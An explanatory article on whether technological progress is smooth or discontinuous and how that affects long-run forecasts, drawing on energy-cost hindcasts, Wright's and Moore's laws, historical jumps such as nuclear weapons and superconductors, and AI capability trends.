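# Smooth and discontinuous technological progress in long-run forecasting

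## What it means for progress to be smooth or discontinuous

Long-run technology forecasting tries to estimate how capable, cheap or widespread a technology will be many years from now. Governments and companies rely on such forecasts to plan power grids, set climate targets or decide how soon to prepare for more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most forecasters start from a record of past improvement and then predict how it will continue. Progress is smooth when it continues roughly as one would expect from that record, and discontinuous when a single advance far exceeds that expectation.

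The choice between these assumptions hardly matters over a year or two, but over decades it can determine the answer. Suppose a planner wants to know whether a new low-carbon source of electricity will become cheaper than fossil power within 25 years. In this invented example, the new source costs $100 per megawatt-hour today and fossil power costs $50. Next year the new source will cost $98 if its cost falls by 2% a year, or $95 if it falls by 5%. After 25 years, the slower rate gives a cost of about $60, which is still more than fossil power, and the faster rate gives about $28, which is little more than half the cost of fossil power. A laboratory breakthrough that halved the new source's cost would close the gap in whatever year it arrived.

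A planner who projects a constant 2% a year without explicitly including breakthroughs still assumes either that none will come or that they will come about as often, and matter about as much, as those already in the record.

In AI, the same gap opens within a few years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on largely software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is a little over six doublings away. Those doublings would take about 22 months at that pace, or three years and four months at the slower long-run pace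 of about 197 days per doubling that METR (2026) had reported in January. A stall, or a new training method that skipped several doublings at once, would make both estimates wrong.

### Metrics, trends and curves

A metric is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly, and a trend is the path it has followed. One technology has many metrics, and it may greatly change one while barely affecting another. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses the example of the cotton gin, the machine that pulls seeds out of cotton fibre. The metrics it lists include the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers.

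Extrapolation extends a trend past its last observation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a curve to the historical data and read the forecast off its continuation. Success depends on picking a suitable curve. With linear growth, the metric increases by the same amount each year. With exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor each year, so it doubles at regular intervals. With hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

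| Year | Linear: adds 10 a year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 19 | 290 | 373 | 2,000 |

All three curves start at 100 and reach 200 in year 10, and between those points they differ so little that noisy data could easily make them indistinguishable. By year 19, the hyperbola is nearly seven times as high as the straight line. It goes to infinity in year 20, which no real quantity does, so anyone who extends a hyperbola also has to explain what will stop the growth.

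Sometimes the data do favour one curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fits the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also decided against an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit, because it had seen no sign of levelling off. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would have produced very different estimates of the limit.

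Forecasters who agree on the type of curve must still choose which stretch of the past to fit. In January 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, noted that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent doublings looked quicker, though perhaps only by chance, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure from November came from newer and harder tasks, so it does not establish how far off her forecast was.

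### Discontinuities, measured in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as an abrupt advance far above what extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted. The investigation is a collection of historical cases that the group updated until 2020. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress, meaning how many years earlier the advance came than it would have at the previous rate.

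In their worked example, a metric stood at 600 units when it was last measured five years ago, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Equivalently, the old trend would have reached 610 by today and needed another 95 years to reach 800.

The calculation uses ratios when the trend is exponential. If the metric had been doubling every ten years, a rise from 600 to 800 in five years would be only about four years of progress at that rate, so the new development would have come slightly late.

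AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a point can be decades ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

Some events that look abrupt do not count as discontinuities. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero, because the years without progress cancel the years gained in the step. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of something new. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such beginnings separately.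 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) In all other cases, the result depends on a researcher's judgment of the earlier trend, and the same event can appear larger or smaller on a different metric or scale.

### Four shapes of progress

Four patterns of progress are easy to confuse. In steady progress, a metric keeps improving at its old rate. In a jump in level, it makes one sudden gain and then resumes its old rate. A change of pace is a lasting change in the rate, with or without a jump in level. For example, the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the arrival of the printing press. Progress can also be very fast but continuous, when a metric follows a curve that was already steep.

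The table below uses invented figures. A forecaster looks at a metric in 2029 and again in 2031, and something may or may not happen to the metric in 2030.

| Shape | Record in 2029 | Forecast for 2031 | Level in 2031 | How it looks in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 600, rising 2 a year | 604 | 604 | On schedule |
| Jump in level | 600, rising 2 a year | 604 | 804 | 100 years early, rising 2 a year again |
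| Change of pace | 600, rising 2 a year | 604 | 622 | 9 years early, now rising 20 a year |
| Very fast but continuous | 600, doubling every year | 2,400 | 2,400 | On schedule, after a fourfold rise |

In 2029 the records for steady progress, a jump and a change of pace are identical, so a forecaster cannot distinguish them by fitting a curve, however carefully. The forecaster needs evidence from outside the record, such as how often comparable trends have jumped or what is happening in the laboratories.

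The change of pace also looks minor at first. Nine years of progress is below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses, and in 2031 the forecaster could easily mistake the extra 18 units for a small one-off jump. By 2050 the metric that jumped is at 842 and the one that changed pace is at 1,002. As a rule of thumb, the researchers at AI Impacts keep their estimate of the trend after one surprising point, but start a new, faster trend after two in a row.

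The doubling metric contains no discontinuity. A forecaster who drew a straight line through its last two values, 300 and 600, would have predicted 1,200 for 2031. The true figure of 2,400 would then look like a breakthrough, but only because the forecaster had fitted a straight line to exponential growth.

### Where the assumption does its work

In climate policy, the assumption enters through integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate in one computer model. Analysts use them to project emissions and the cost of cutting them. In a typical model, the analyst supplies population and income growth, and the program calculates energy demand. It then selects the cheapest mix of technologies that can meet that demand, within limits on how quickly each can expand, and estimates the resulting emissions and warming. The analyst may enter each technology's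 future costs year by year, or may tie them to deployment, so that a technology gets cheaper as people build more of it. Either way, the cost path is usually a smooth curve, and the results include a breakthrough only if the analyst has put one in. With the invented prices from earlier, the new source spreads widely if the analyst enters $28, but spreads little at $60 unless a carbon price makes up the difference.

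In AI, the assumption matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, so better systems arrive sooner and then do more of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the common name for this, recursive self-improvement. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and continuous or discontinuous depending on whether it breaks with the trend before it. By one common yardstick, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even that is fast compared with 3% annual growth, at which a doubling takes more than twenty years.

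A takeoff can easily be both continuous and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, which discusses a model by Tom Davidson, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is very steep. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. On the strict definition, this kind of feedback loop is not a discontinuity, because each step comes only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts grants that if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a discontinuity.

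It can be hard to tell a jump from a change of pace, as recent estimates of AI progress show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which would be a change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at the model Mythos and progress at the old rate otherwise. He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the estimate.

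### Three views

Forecasters hold three broad views about how smooth progress will be. Some expect past trends to continue and treat a well-chosen curve as the best available forecast, even decades ahead. Others expect breakthroughs to disrupt trends, so they give substantial weight to outcomes far from any curve that fits the past. A third group expects progress to be smooth within each technology but to change pace when one technology replaces another.

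Researchers disagree about how often historical trends have jumped, and how much the answer depends on the choice of metric and scale. They interpret the record of energy forecasts differently. They also disagree about what measured progress in AI shows so far and whether to expect a jump as systems approach human level.

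## The view that past trends continue

J. Doyne Farmer, François Lafond and their colleagues at the University of Oxford have made the most thoroughly tested case for extrapolation. They start by comparing three energy sources. The inflation-adjusted price of US coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive since the early plants. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. A sceptic may ask why any of these patterns should continue, since coal could become cheap over the next 20 years and solar expensive again.

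In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a forecasting method on past data, an approach called hindcasting. Using the cost records of 53 technologies, they made forecasts from the data available at each date and measured how wrong those forecasts were.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, hold that the unit cost of an improving technology is predictable even though the innovations that lower it are not. They also stress that most technologies do not get cheaper at all. In American price data for manufactured goods from 1958 to 2011, the annual price change for most products was close to zero, and only a few prices fell by as much as 16% a year. Someone who expects trends to continue will therefore expect no progress from most technologies.

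### Moore's law as a random walk

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage each year, and that percentage differs between technologies. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, the cost follows a straight line whose slope, called the drift, is written μ.

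Forecasters have usually drawn the best-fitting line through the data and treated departures from it as temporary. If a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 20% dearer than the line this year, they expect the cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise

To forecast log cost τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest log cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. Under this rule a shock does not fade. If modules become 20% more expensive, the next forecast starts from the higher price.

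The forecast has two sources of error. The first is the random shocks that will hit the cost in each of the next τ years. If the shocks are independent and each has variance K², their sum has variance τK². The second is the error in the estimated drift. The forecaster has estimated the drift from only m noisy yearly changes, so the estimate has variance K²/m. Projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m), which the table gives in units of K².

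| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks | Error in drift, 5 past years | Total, 5 past years | Total, 30 past years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 33 |

With five years of data, error in estimating the drift accounts for a sixth of the variance in forecast error one year ahead and four fifths 20 years ahead. A forecast based on a short record can therefore be good for next year but very poor for 2045.

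### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 cost records, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including those for crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Most of the remaining 53 were for chemicals, and the others were for products such as transistors, solar modules, beer and television sets.

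For each technology, the researchers made forecasts from every possible past year. They estimated the drift from the five yearly changes leading up to that year, then forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes, a very short history, because this allowed more tests.

Raw errors from different technologies are hard to compare, because transistor costs vary far more than milk costs. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated yearly noise and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the rescaled errors of a one-year forecast for beer and a 20-year forecast for transistors should come from the same distribution. They predicted a Student distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails than a normal bell curve, because the forecaster also has to estimate the noise from a few years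 of data.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest version. Good or bad years tend to follow years of the same kind, so shocks partly reinforce each other. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it at 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors. With that correction, the errors from all technologies and horizons fell close to the predicted curve.

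That agreement is partly built in, because Farmer and Lafond chose the parameter to fit the size of the errors. Estimates of it from the individual cost records average only about 0.25. But a single value had to fit the errors at all 20 horizons, and there was no guarantee that any value would. The forecasts also overlap heavily, since the 53 records contain only about 1,000 yearly observations in total. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same overlaps and checked that the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

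Forecasts also improved when they used longer histories, up to the 16 years the data allowed. If technologies often changed pace, older data would make forecasts less accurate. At horizons beyond 11 years, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes, which gave an average fall of about 10% a year with yearly noise of about 15%. Those figures imply a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for runs of good and bad years, the estimate would have been about 1%.

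The same figures give a median of about 30 cents for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical module cost that year at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, so the forecast was slightly too high.

### Wright's law

Moore's law relates cost to time, whereas Wright's law, or the experience curve, relates it to cumulative production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour cost of making aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that he found much slower progress in raw materials, at about 5% per doubling.

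Unit cost is aXᵇ, where a is the cost of the first unit, X is cumulative output and b is negative. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2ᵇ, so a 20% fall corresponds to b of about −0.32. In an invented example, a unit costs $100 once the industry has made 1,000 of them.

| Doublings | Cumulative output | Units added | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | $100 |
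| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $80 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | $64 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 4,000 | $51 |

Three doublings of cumulative output leave cost at 51% of its starting level, because each 20% fall applies to a cost that has already fallen. Each doubling requires the industry to make as many units as it has made in its whole history, so the speed of progress depends on how fast output grows. At the past growth rate of solar module production, three doublings take six or seven years, but at the growth rate of American milk production they take about three centuries.

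Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, say that biased samples almost surely explain why the 20% figure was so prominent in early studies. Their own estimates vary by technology, implying a fall per doubling of about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules and 44% for transistors.

They also turned Wright's law from a single line into a probabilistic forecast. In it, the yearly change in log cost equals a constant times the yearly change in log cumulative output, plus noise. The error formula keeps the τ for future shocks, but the second term now depends on how fast output will grow compared with the past. If growth stays constant, the formula again reduces to τ + τ²/m. If a government triples the growth rate, the variance from misjudging the slope becomes nine times as large, so an experience curve is least certain when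 someone uses it to plan a crash programme.

Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 technologies with the same kind of hindcasts. They gave each forecast the true future output, which a real forecaster would not know, yet Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's because output had mostly grown at a steady percentage rate. Cumulative output is a running total, so it grew even more smoothly and closely followed a time trend. For solar modules, multiplying the slope of the experience curve by the growth of cumulative output gives a yearly fall of 0.1209 in log cost, while the time trend alone gives 0.1213.

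Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their expansion must slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible plans for cutting emissions. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it an open question which law forecasts better.

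Way and colleagues applied the probabilistic version of Wright's law to solar and wind power, batteries, and electrolyzers, which split water to make hydrogen. They first tested it by forecasting costs from successive past years, using the deployment that actually followed. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their intervals were correspondingly wide. For coal, oil and gas, they used a different model, in which prices tend to return to a long-run average.

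Adding more causes to a formula, such as research spending or patents, may not improve its forecasts. In an earlier test that Way and colleagues cite, a formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws forecast far worse than either law alone. Short records contain too little data to estimate the extra parameters reliably, so those parameters mostly fit noise. Tsai and colleagues found no forecasting method that researchers generally accept as superior.

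### Why many small steps should add up to a smooth trend

Suppose engineers work on 100 separate improvements to a product each year, and each has a 10% chance of cutting the cost by 1%. About ten succeed in an average year, and in most years the cost falls by between 7% and 13%. Now suppose they work on one big project a year instead, with a 10% chance of cutting the cost by 63%. Average progress on a log scale is about the same, but there is a 35% chance that ten years pass without any progress. A trend line would describe the first product's cost well and the second's badly.

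Steady demand should also help keep progress smooth. If buyers care about cost, firms have a reason to work constantly on lowering it and to adopt each improvement as soon as it is profitable. A large, easy gain is then unlikely to go unused for decades and be made all at once. When one line of work stalls, firms can move their money and engineers to another.

Real costs are much noisier than those in the example with 100 projects. The cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, but the yearly noise was about 15%. Across the 53 technologies, faster progress generally came with more noise. Some shocks evidently affected the whole industry at once, as when shortages of key inputs raised solar costs in the mid-2000s. Over a decade, the trend is still larger than the noise, because it grows in proportion to time while independent noise grows only with the square root of time.

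A smooth total can also combine parts that follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of solar and wind power into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other investment costs of wind power have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install.

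Suppose a $100 cost consists of $50 for a turbine that gets 4% cheaper each year and $50 for installation that never gets cheaper. The total falls by 2% in the first year. Extending that 2% for 50 years gives $36, but adding up the two parts gives $56. An old trend can fail just because the part that was improving becomes a small share of the total. On this reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Four years earlier, Farmer and his co-authors on the Way paper had forecast wind costs with a single experience curve and no floor.

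### Which technologies the tests cover

The cost records come from technologies that lasted long enough for someone to collect data on them. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased because it comes from published experience curves. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. This shows that the result does not depend on a few technologies, but it cannot correct a bias that all the records share.

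A subtler problem is that the 53 technologies were chosen for having improved significantly over their whole record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster at the time could not have known which promising technologies would stall, so the published errors are probably somewhat smaller than that forecaster would have made on a mixed set of candidates.

Nearly all the tests also concern cost, which is a poor measure of what a technology can do. Televisions from 1980 and 2010 are very different products, even if each counts as one unit. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better manufacturing of a fixed aircraft design and left out improvement from new designs. Farmer and Lafond reply that such problems add noise, so forecasts should get better with units that hold quality constant. That is a fair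 answer for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour stays the same, but a weaker one for new abilities. None of the 53 records resembles METR's time horizon for AI models, so successful forecasts of those records give only indirect support for extending that trend.

Forecasters cannot fit a curve to a technology that does not yet exist. Way and colleagues accept this limit and suggest asking experts where data are missing, though they cite evidence that extrapolation has been more reliable than expert judgment where both were possible.

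Fusion power has no history of commercial plants, so there is no cost trend to extend. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds Wright's law to a model of what fusion plants will cost, but the analyst has to choose both the cost of the first unit and the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. The curve looks the same as the one for solar modules, but its slope is assumed rather than estimated from past costs. After ten doublings, a 10% fall per doubling leaves 35% of the original cost, and a 20% fall leaves 11%.

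### Whether production causes costs to fall

Wright's law is most useful to governments if making more of something causes its cost to fall. Subsidies for solar panels would then also make future panels cheaper. But falling costs attract buyers, which increases production, so the same relationship between cost and production could appear because lower costs led to more production.

Way and colleagues illustrate this criticism with a model from the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that making more of a product does nothing to lower its cost, but that it gets 5% cheaper each year because of research done elsewhere. Demand grows by 15% a year for unrelated reasons and by another 5% because of the lower price, so output grows by about 20% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative output would show a steady fall of about 16% per doubling. But a government that paid for an extra doubling would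 get no cost reduction from it.

Separating the two effects requires a case where production rose for reasons other than price. Way and colleagues cite research by Lafond and others on American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered tanks because it needed them to win, whatever they cost. Output soared and then dropped sharply when the war ended, so it did not simply increase with time. About half of the fall in costs was associated with production and about half with a general trend over time.

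If the same split held for a product with a 20% experience curve, an extra doubling would cut its cost by about 11%. That is still a substantial effect, but wartime factories may be a poor guide to batteries or solar farms. Lafond and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the correlation is well established but the causal link is not. They also cite researchers who found rapid improvement in technologies with hardly any commercial production, which an experience curve cannot explain.

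The defenders also reply that a forecaster does not need to know the cause as long as the whole feedback between price and demand continues. This works for extending current growth, but a government cannot rely on it to predict the effect of a new subsidy.

### What the error band covers

If deployment is fast, Way and colleagues' 95% interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The interval accounts for future shocks like those in the record, including some stalls and reversals, and for possible error in the estimated trend. Farmer and Lafond point out that several technologies in their data changed trend abruptly, so the forecast errors they measured already include the effect of such breaks.

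The band leaves almost no room for a sudden breakthrough unlike any in the technology's history. In Farmer and Lafond's solar model, the chance that module prices halve within one year is about 1 in 20,000. The data include only about 1,000 yearly observations across all 53 technologies, too few to check odds that small. AI Impacts counts an advance as a moderate discontinuity if it is worth at least ten extra years of progress. Even the smallest such advance, if it came in a single year, would be more than six standard deviations from the trend, which is practically impossible under the model. Farmer and Lafond looked for fatter tails and found little evidence of them, but a sample of this size could easily miss rare events.

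A wide interval also cannot show that the forecaster is tracking the wrong technology. The solar interval covers only the cost of solar power, and it would be just as wide if another energy source were about to make solar obsolete. Way and colleagues reply that they use broad categories, so a new type of solar cell would continue the existing curve. They add that any wholly new energy source would need decades to reach global scale. The second reply depends on how slowly people build power plants, so it would be much weaker for a technology that can spread as software.

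## The view that breakthroughs break trends

The Oxford forecasters predict each technology's progress from its own past record. Critics of extrapolation reply that the most important advances come from outside any such record, when someone finds a different principle for doing the same job. On this view, a good average score in hindcasts offers little reassurance, because a planner most needs to know about the few cases where the forecast will be badly wrong.

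### Paradigms and the breaks between them

The economist Giovanni Dosi supplied much of this view's vocabulary in 1982. Park and Magee (2016) summarise his account in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*. A technological paradigm is a model of which problems engineers should work on and how they should solve them. Engineers who share a paradigm make small improvements along a trajectory. A new paradigm makes much of the old knowledge useless and starts a new trajectory. A curve fitted to the old trajectory therefore describes only how fast engineers were solving the old problems.

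In papers from 1986 and 1990, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson described a similar cycle in industries such as cement, glass and airlines. A long period of small improvements ends when an innovation has such a large advantage in cost or performance that the old technology can't compete, even with greater scale or efficiency. Firms then settle on a dominant design, a standard form of the new product, and small improvements resume.

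Tushman and Anderson called these innovations technological discontinuities, but an innovation can meet their definition without putting any metric far ahead of its trend. In 1998 Rice and colleagues defined a "game changer" as an innovation with the potential for a five- to tenfold gain in performance and a 30–50% cut in cost. Solar modules were getting about 10% cheaper every year, so halving their price equals less than seven years of progress, which AI Impacts would not count even as a moderate discontinuity. For a product that gets 1% cheaper a year, the same cut equals 69 years of progress.

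Park and Magee go further and hold that nobody has found a statistically reliable jump in performance. The published examples mostly come from fast-improving fields, where a few missing data points can make steady progress look abrupt. They therefore looked for breaks in knowledge, using the network of citations between patents. Their best measure is

P × N / (1 + B + N)

where P is the patent's persistence (how much of its knowledge survives in later patents), N is the number of separate lines of development it joins, and B is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. In an invented case, a patent with a persistence of 0.8 that joins three lines and cites four patents scores 0.30. If it joined only one line, it would score 0.13.

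Park and Magee planted a breakthrough patent in each of many simulated networks, and this measure ranked it among the top three patents 96–99% of the time. It also gave high ranks to three real patents behind the giant magnetoresistance sensor, which reads data from hard disks. The simulated test was rather easy, since they had designed the planted patent to join two lines of development and to persist, both of which raise a patent's score. Because persistence depends on what later inventors cite, the measure can identify past breakthroughs but cannot predict the next one.

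### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the relative effectiveness of explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

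Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings, one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 requires about eleven more, which at that rate would have taken roughly 5,600 years, based on rounded figures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) estimates the jump at about 7,000 years.

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from inside the atomic nucleus, where far stronger forces hold the particles together. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out. If each causes two, the number doubles every generation, and after 80 doublings a single fission has become more than 10²⁴, enough to split about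 half a kilogram of uranium in around a millionth of a second.

In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for a chain reaction to grow. An explosion requires a critical mass, which varies with the material and its arrangement. Engineers therefore could not start with a nuclear bomb slightly better than TNT and improve it by a few percent a year.

The discovery also came late, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence of fission in Berlin in December 1938. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible until a few years before their use, so no government had considered such a programme and turned it down. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research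 before.

In AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Katja Grace argued in 2015 that the critical mass explains only part of the jump. On her account, it explains why the first bomb had to be so powerful, and the late discovery of fission explains why governments would pay for it at once. Had physicists understood fission for decades, governments could have waited until the smallest workable bomb was just worth its price. Instead the Americans tried to build one almost as soon as they realised it was feasible, which suggests that it had been worth building for some time.

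### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one discovered, in 1911, has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin. Researchers then slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures. In 1957 physicists developed the BCS theory, which explained superconductivity in metals, and they took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

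In 1986 researchers found a ceramic, LaBaCuO₄, that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. AI Impacts counts this as 26 years of progress, but the material was more surprising than the temperature, since physicists had not expected a ceramic containing oxygen to superconduct at such a high temperature. A year later, researchers found that a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, superconducted above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and at that rate a gain of nearly 60 kelvin would take about 140 years. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

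Theory misled forecasters here more than the trend did. Extending the old trend would have put such a material in the 22nd century, while the supposed ceiling would have ruled it out entirely.

The new ceramics can also be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin. Earlier superconductors generally needed liquid helium, which is scarcer and much colder. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and most hospital MRI scanners still use an older niobium-titanium alloy cooled with helium. The 140-year jump in temperature therefore did not bring a comparable advance in superconducting machines.

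### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices in tasks ranging from drawing graphics to training AI models. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. With the best possible method, the work grows roughly as n^ω when n is very large, where ω is called the exponent. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

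Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The method extends to larger matrices by dividing each matrix into four blocks, then dividing each block the same way, and so on. Each doubling of the matrix width n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

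*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records since then. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the exponent to 2.375477. In August 2026 it stood at 2.371177, a record set by Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They note that every improvement in the past 40 years had relied on one technique, the laser method. Their improvement lowered the exponent by 0.00016 and required an optimisation with about 7 million adjustable parameters.

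In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This bound is 0.121 lower than the one in August, a drop that would have taken six years or a thousand at the earlier rate of progress, depending on which period is used to calculate that rate.

| Stretch of record | Total fall in exponent | Average fall per year | Years needed for a fall of 0.121 |
|---|---|---|---|
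| 1969–1990 | 0.432 | 0.021 | 6 |
| 1969–August 2026 | 0.436 | 0.0077 | 16 |
| 1990–August 2026 | 0.0043 | 0.00012 | about 1,000 |

The last row would have been the natural choice for a forecaster in August 2026, because progress had been slow for 36 years. But the early record contained leaps. In 1981, Arnold Schönhage lowered the exponent from 2.780 to 2.522, a drop more than twice as large as the one in October 2026. A forecaster who gave those early years some weight would not have known when the next leap would come, but would have allowed for the possibility of one.

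The new proof uses a different principle, which *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains. Two polynomials with ten coefficients each can be multiplied using 19 multiplications, rather than one for each of the 100 pairs of coefficients, by evaluating both at 19 points, multiplying the two values at each point, and reconstructing the product from the results. OpenAI's model found a way to compute several polynomial products together with fewer multiplications, and to use this to multiply matrices faster.

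Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version. From c polynomial multiplications he obtains c + 2 useful products, at the price of slightly longer inputs. By repeating the trick, he can get as close as he likes to an exponent of

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

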